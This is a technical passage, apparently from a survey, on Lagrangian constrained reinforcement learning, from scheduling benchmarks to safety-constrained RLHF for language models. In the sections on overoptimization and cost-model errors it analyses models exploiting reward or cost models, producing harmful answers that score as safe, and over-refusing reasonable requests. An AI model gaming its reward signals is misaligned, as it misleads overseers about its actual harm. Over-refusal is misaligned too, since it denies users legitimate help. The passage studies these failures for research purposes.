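| FOCOPS | Constrained update | Latest episodes | 3 of 8 |
| P3O | Penalty | Latest episodes | 3 of 8 |
| OnCRPO | Switches between reward and cost | Latest episodes | 3 of 8 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Multiplier | Stored episodes | 2 of 8 |
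| DDPG-Lagrangian | Multiplier | Stored episodes | 1 of 8 |
| SAC-PID | Multiplier with PID control | Stored episodes | 1 of 8 |

TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often, but the three off-policy methods with multipliers met it in only 4 of 24 cases, so the results neither favour nor rule out multipliers in general. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the off-policy methods may have done poorly because of the mismatch, noted earlier, between stored costs and the current policy.

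At least one algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward while keeping its cost below 25 in inventory management, generator scheduling, grid storage and both maintenance problems. None did so in material blending or the two chemical production scheduling tasks. In those three tasks, a small change in an action can make a plan infeasible, and its effects may appear several periods later. Ramanujam and colleagues think this makes the multiplier noisy and the policy unstable, though they did not test this explanation separately.

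An agent can also meet the limit without producing a valid schedule. The benchmark combines violations of many per-step rules into one cumulative cost. In one of the chemical production tasks, each stock level outside its bounds adds 1 to the cost in each period. An episode has 30 periods, so a policy can stay within the limit of 25 and still violate a bound in most of them. The environment also repairs many infeasible proposals before carrying them out and adds a cost based on the size of the correction. The executed plan may therefore be valid when the agent's proposal was not.

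### Validity by construction, cumulative cost by multiplier

These methods can leave the per-step rules to the policy's construction and use a multiplier only for cumulative costs. With a mask m(s, a) that equals 1 for valid actions and 0 otherwise, the policy is

π(a | s) = m(s, a) exp(ℓ(s, a)) / Σ_b m(s, b) exp(ℓ(s, b)),

where ℓ(s, a) is the network's score for action a. Training then uses A_r − λA_c and the usual update for λ. One multiplier per budget is enough, however many per-step rules there are.

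The zero-duality-gap argument still applies if the policy can represent every distribution over valid actions. Excluding action a in state s means setting x(s, a) = 0 in the occupancy measure. This condition is linear, so the set of achievable occupancy measures remains convex. The bound on λ* now requires a policy that obeys the per-step rules and has slack in its budget.

In the example with two machines, masking the plan that repairs both changes the optimal multiplier from 2.5 to 1.5. The best policy then repairs one machine in half the weeks and the other in the rest, earning 8.5 and spending 3 a week on average. The rule lowers the average reward by 1 unit a week. At λ = 1.5, the forbidden plan has a penalised reward of 17 − 1.5 × 6 = 8, compared with 4 for either permitted repair, so removing the mask after training could lead the crew to break the rule every week. Because the two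 permitted repairs tie, training still needs one of the remedies for ties described earlier.

A circuit or a flow with rejection could replace the mask, but neither Ling and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a limit on cumulative cost. Ling and colleagues note that most algorithms for actions with several components can train a circuit policy. The algorithm they use raises the probability of the best action among sampled candidates. If it ranked the candidates by Q_r − λQ_c, it could switch between tied actions as the greedy agent did, although its entropy bonus would soften the switching.

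Checking each action separately can also lead to a state with no valid action. Suppose every machine needs a service at least once every ten weeks and at most three may be out at once. If four machines reach their deadline in the same week, no valid plan exists, even though every earlier plan passed the check. A crew that knows the deadlines can also exclude plans that lead to such a week. When random breakdowns make such weeks impossible to foresee, a state-wise multiplier could make them rarer by discouraging the crew from letting several deadlines coincide, but it would not eliminate them.

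## Constrained training of language models

Masks and circuits require rules that a program can check. No program can reliably check whether a written answer is harmful, so developers train one model to score harm and use a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average harm score of another model's answers.

### A written answer as one action

Given a prompt x, a language model writes an answer y = (y_1, …, y_T) one token at a time, so

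ln π(y | x) = Σ ln π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

A language model is an autoregressive policy, so choosing tokens one at a time does not by itself create a duality gap. Reward and constraint scores usually apply to the whole answer, in which case each prompt leads to a single decision, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the action.

The scores come from people who compare two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that they prefer y to y′ with probability

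1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))).

Developers fit a reward model r to comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model c to comparisons of harm. A score difference of 2 means that raters choose the better answer 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model on such scores. They are less reliable for text unlike the training data, so RLHF also penalises the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. The constrained problem is to

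maximise E[r(x, y)] − β E[KL(π, π_ref)], subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

### The best response to a fixed multiplier

For a fixed λ, let u = r − λc and define

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(u(x, y)/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives u = β ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β ln Z_λ. Substituting this into the penalised objective for one prompt gives

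E[u] − β KL(π, π_ref) = β ln Z_λ(x) − β KL(π, π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_λ and negative otherwise, so π_λ is the unique best response to λ. H-CVPO reweights actions in a similar way but starts from the current policy.

If the reference model gives the risky and safe answers equal probability, the KL penalty removes the tie just as an entropy bonus does. With β = 0.1, a multiplier of λ = 1 + 0.1 ln 1.5 ≈ 1.041 gives exactly the 40% policy. But the policy remains sensitive to λ. If λ is 0.05 too low, the probability of the risky answer rises from 40% to 52%.

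For real answers, Z_λ is a sum over about 10^470 possible texts. Writing from π_λ one token at a time would require

π_λ(y_t | prefix) = π_ref(y_t | prefix) × Z_λ(prefix and y_t) / Z_λ(prefix),

where Z_λ of a prefix is the average of exp(u/β) over all the ways the reference model might complete it. A score for the unfinished text does not provide this average, so developers train a network to approximate π_λ.

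### Safe RLHF

The best-known early method is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

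Comparing two answers shows which is worse, but not whether either is acceptable. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative scores, so that zero marks the boundary between them. They wanted every answer to score at most zero, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead.

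Training alternates PPO updates with updates to λ. The algorithm charges half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, and divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, which gives

(r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) × (KL penalty per unit of β).

The KL penalty has weight β(1 + λ)/2 relative to r − λc, so it doubles when λ rises from 1 to 3. As λ grows without limit, the exponent in the closed form approaches −2c/β instead of minus infinity, so even a very large multiplier leaves harmful answers with some probability. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same division by 1 + λ to models that also take images as input.

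Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. The share of answers that human annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means judges would prefer its answers about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively.

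Each round also brought new prompts, labels and scoring models, so the multiplier was not the only reason for this improvement. A narrower test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to λ* leads to the same policy if the KL penalty is the same. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from the gaps between the tested weights, the changing KL penalty or the course of training.

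### Keeping reward models within their useful range

A multiplier can also prevent a language model from exploiting its reward models. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) define a proxy point as the reward beyond which further increases make the text worse. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards, one for matching the wording of a human reply and one for matching its intent. They used an average of other automatic measures in place of human judgement. The best pair of proxy points differed from the points found for each reward separately, because the rewards were correlated.

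Their most successful methods reverse the usual roles. They minimise the KL divergence from the reference model, subject to each reward reaching its proxy point. With multipliers μ_i, the best response is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(Σ μ_i r_i(x, y)).

If the constraint requires a reward to equal its target, μ_i can become negative and lower a reward that exceeds the target. This version ended training with the highest evaluation score, slightly ahead of one that set only a minimum. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. When training lasted three times as long, the constrained method was more stable than PPO with fixed weights.

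Moskovitz and colleagues needed several runs to locate the proxy points, though they also tested a search that adjusts the targets within a single run. Both approaches need occasional access to the true measure of quality. The method also keeps multipliers between −1 and 1, which limits how strongly training can enforce a target. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested the method with a single learned reward model and, because learning was slow, bounded the multipliers with simple clipping instead of the original smooth tanh function.

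### Finding the multiplier before training

The closed form also gives the dual function:

D(λ) = λd + β E_x[ln E_{y∼π_ref}[exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)]].

The inner average uses only answers from the reference model. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore generate and score these answers once, minimise D to find λ, and then train the language model once with λ fixed.

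The curvature of D is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β. In the example with two answers, the curvature at the optimum is 0.24/0.1 = 2.4, so D has a smooth minimum there instead of the kink it has without the KL penalty. The paper bounds the curvature by G/β for safety scores of size at most G, but the variance of such scores can be as large as G², so the general bound is G²/β. With large scores, updates to λ may need smaller steps than the paper implies.

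Huang and colleagues set the limit as a required improvement in average score over the reference model. When scores are learned from comparisons, adding the same number of points to every answer to a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. This shift changes the average score but not the improvement, so it doesn't affect whether a model meets the limit.

In the training stage, the main algorithm, MoCAN, relabels pairs of answers according to r − λ*c and then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), a supervised method that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. When no reward or cost model is available, a variant called PECAN first trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety. An answer's scores are the logarithm of the factor by which each model raises its probability.

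Experiments with MoCAN and PECAN used Alpaca-7B and the scoring models from Safe RLHF. λ was calculated for eight safety targets, from a 1.4-point decline to a 5.4-point improvement, using 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The safety of the trained models was close to the predictions and nearly met the targets. This shows that the optimisation worked, but the test could not detect the cost model's mistakes because the same model supplied the training signal. With GPT-4 as the judge, MoCAN had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety among the methods compared, including Safe RLHF, and PECAN did slightly worse.

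About 600 prompts were enough for a stable λ, but with fewer than 100 answers per prompt, λ came out too high, especially for strict targets. This is probably because the exponential gives most of the weight to a few high-scoring answers. If a small sample contains no very safe answer, λ has to be larger to reach the same average.

Several related methods also reduce the amount of training:

- *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses DPO but trains a new policy after each change in λ. Huang and colleagues point out that it also lets λ fall below zero, where the objective would reward harm.
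- *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) splits the exponential into exp(r/β) × exp(−λc/β), so developers can train for helpfulness and then adjust the result for safety.
- *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains two models instead of three and proves bounds on the reward shortfall and the constraint violation.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged. It chooses λ on a small set of examples and applies the penalty while generating text. This solves the average-cost problem if the algorithm samples whole answers, but is only a heuristic if it adjusts each token, since the exact adjustment depends on all possible completions.

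### An optimistic method and its guarantees

A network may not be able to reproduce π_λ, so a multiplier calculated in advance may not meet the limit after training. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, therefore return to updating the policy and λ together. They place earlier methods in a common framework:

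| Approach | Policy used for each λ | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | A few gradient steps from the last policy | No guarantee for the final policy |
| Multi-shot methods | A nearly complete training run | Expensive |
| One-shot methods | The closed form π_λ | A network may not reach it |

Their optimistic method first predicts the next policy and multiplier, then returns to the starting point of the iteration and makes the real updates using those predictions. They prove that if the policy can be any distribution over answers, the final policy and multiplier converge to the exact solution, and the error bound shrinks by a constant factor at each iteration.

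An example with two answers shows the benefit. One answer has a reward of 1 but may have a probability of at most 0.3. The reference policy also gives it a probability of 0.3, so that policy is optimal, with λ = 1. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, ordinary primal-dual training oscillates without converging, while the optimistic method converges.

The order of the ordinary updates matters in this example. Near the solution, simultaneous updates with natural-gradient policy steps increase the error by about 2.3% per iteration. Updating λ using the policy just computed instead reduces the error by about 1.5% per iteration, so the optimistic method is not the only way to stop this oscillation.

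For a trained network, the theorem guarantees only that the final policy comes near the solution. The distance depends on errors in the updates and on p_min, the smallest probability of any answer. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, p_min cannot exceed about 10^−470. Even if the bound depended only on the logarithm of p_min, that would contribute a factor of more than 1,000.

The theorem also assumes that the policies the network can represent include a solution to the dual problem. It assumes strict feasibility, but the earlier example with two independent components was strictly feasible and still had a duality gap. A small KL penalty does not close that gap. Autoregressive models are much more flexible, so their duality gap may be small in practice, but the theorem does not establish this.

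Li and colleagues tested the optimistic version on Alpaca-7B with step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable. It met the safety constraint and scored higher on both reward and safety. It changed only the multiplier update, using twice the latest violation minus the previous one to adjust ln λ, while PPO trained the policy as usual. As an earlier section showed, an optimistic multiplier is a form of proportional-integral control, applied here to ln λ. The test does not show whether the optimistic version helps at ordinary step sizes or does better than a tuned PID controller.

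### Limits on tokens and other resources

Longer answers can improve accuracy but take more computation. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length to B tokens by training on

r − λ(L/B − 1),

where L is the length of the answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, B = 1,000 and λ = 0.2. An answer of 3,000 tokens then pays 0.4 more than one of 1,000, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than 40 percentage points. An average suits this purpose, because the model can save tokens on simple arithmetic and spend them on harder problems.

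Other methods set the penalty weight by hand. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes its length limit in a Lagrangian but fixes the multiplier λ, so changing the limit has no effect on the best policy. *BudgetThinker* (2025) gives each answer its own token budget and uses a fixed penalty for missing it, which is larger for answers that are too long than for those that are too short.

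For agents that work over several turns, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) limits how often a run exceeds its budget. Each budget level b has its own multiplier, which changes by

λ_b ← max(0, λ_b + η(p_b − δ)),

where p_b is the share of runs over budget and δ the permitted share. If δ = 5% and 12% of the runs with a small budget overspend, the multiplier for that budget rises even if runs with large budgets never do. Training gives every token in a run the same final score, however, so it penalises useful steps along with the wasteful ones.

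### When safe prompts offset harmful answers

An average is harder to justify for harm, because safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts lead to safe answers with a cost of −2 each, and the other ten lead to harmful answers with a cost of 10 each. The average cost is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". It can affect Safe RLHF, whose cost model gives safe answers negative scores.

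One remedy is to replace c with max(0, c), so that safe answers no longer offset harmful ones. The average in the example is then 1, and a limit of zero requires every answer to be safe. But no policy can be strictly feasible under that limit, so a learned multiplier may rise without bound. A KL-regularised policy, like any softmax policy, also cannot rule out harmful answers completely.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty on the rectified cost instead, and reports better results than Safe RLHF. In the example with two answers and β = 0.1, a fixed weight of 2 reduces the probability of the risky answer to about 1 in 22,000. But if the risky answer to another prompt has a reward of 2.5, the model gives that answer 99.3% of the time under the same weight. The weight has to exceed the largest possible gain in reward, as with fixed penalties for breaking per-step rules, and designers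 cannot know that gain in advance.

Training can also limit the distribution of harm instead of its average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two examples. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. A simpler option is to set a separate limit for each category of prompt, like the separate multipliers for agents' budgets. This prevents harmless answers about cooking from offsetting dangerous answers about chemistry, but answers within a category can still offset one another.

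### When the cost model is wrong

All of these constraints apply to predicted cost, not actual harm. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models correctly classified 85% to 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe, and correctly ranked 74% to 76% of pairs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* warns that a cost model trained on preferences can score safe answers as unsafe, which would make the language model refuse reasonable requests.

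Training can greatly magnify a rare error in the cost model. Suppose the reference model in the two-answer example gives a third answer 0.1% of the time and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two. The third answer earns a reward of 1 and is as harmful as the risky one, but the cost model gives it a cost of 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy that meets the cost limit of 0.4 has λ ≈ 0.66. Its predicted cost is exactly 0.4, but 98.7% of its answers are harmful.

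Huang and colleagues prove that the safety shortfall caused by errors in the cost model is at most proportional to the size of those errors. But they measure the errors on answers from the reference model, where this mistake is rare. In the example, the root-mean-square error in the difference between two answers' costs is about 0.045, while the true average cost exceeds its limit by 0.587.

Developers can look for such errors by collecting new labels for the trained model's outputs. Dai and colleagues did this between rounds, and their final figure of 2.45% comes from human labels, so it does not depend on the cost model being right. A stronger KL penalty reduces the effect of these errors but also limits real improvements in helpfulness. In the example, setting β = 0.5 lowers the harmful share from 98.7% to 40.9%.
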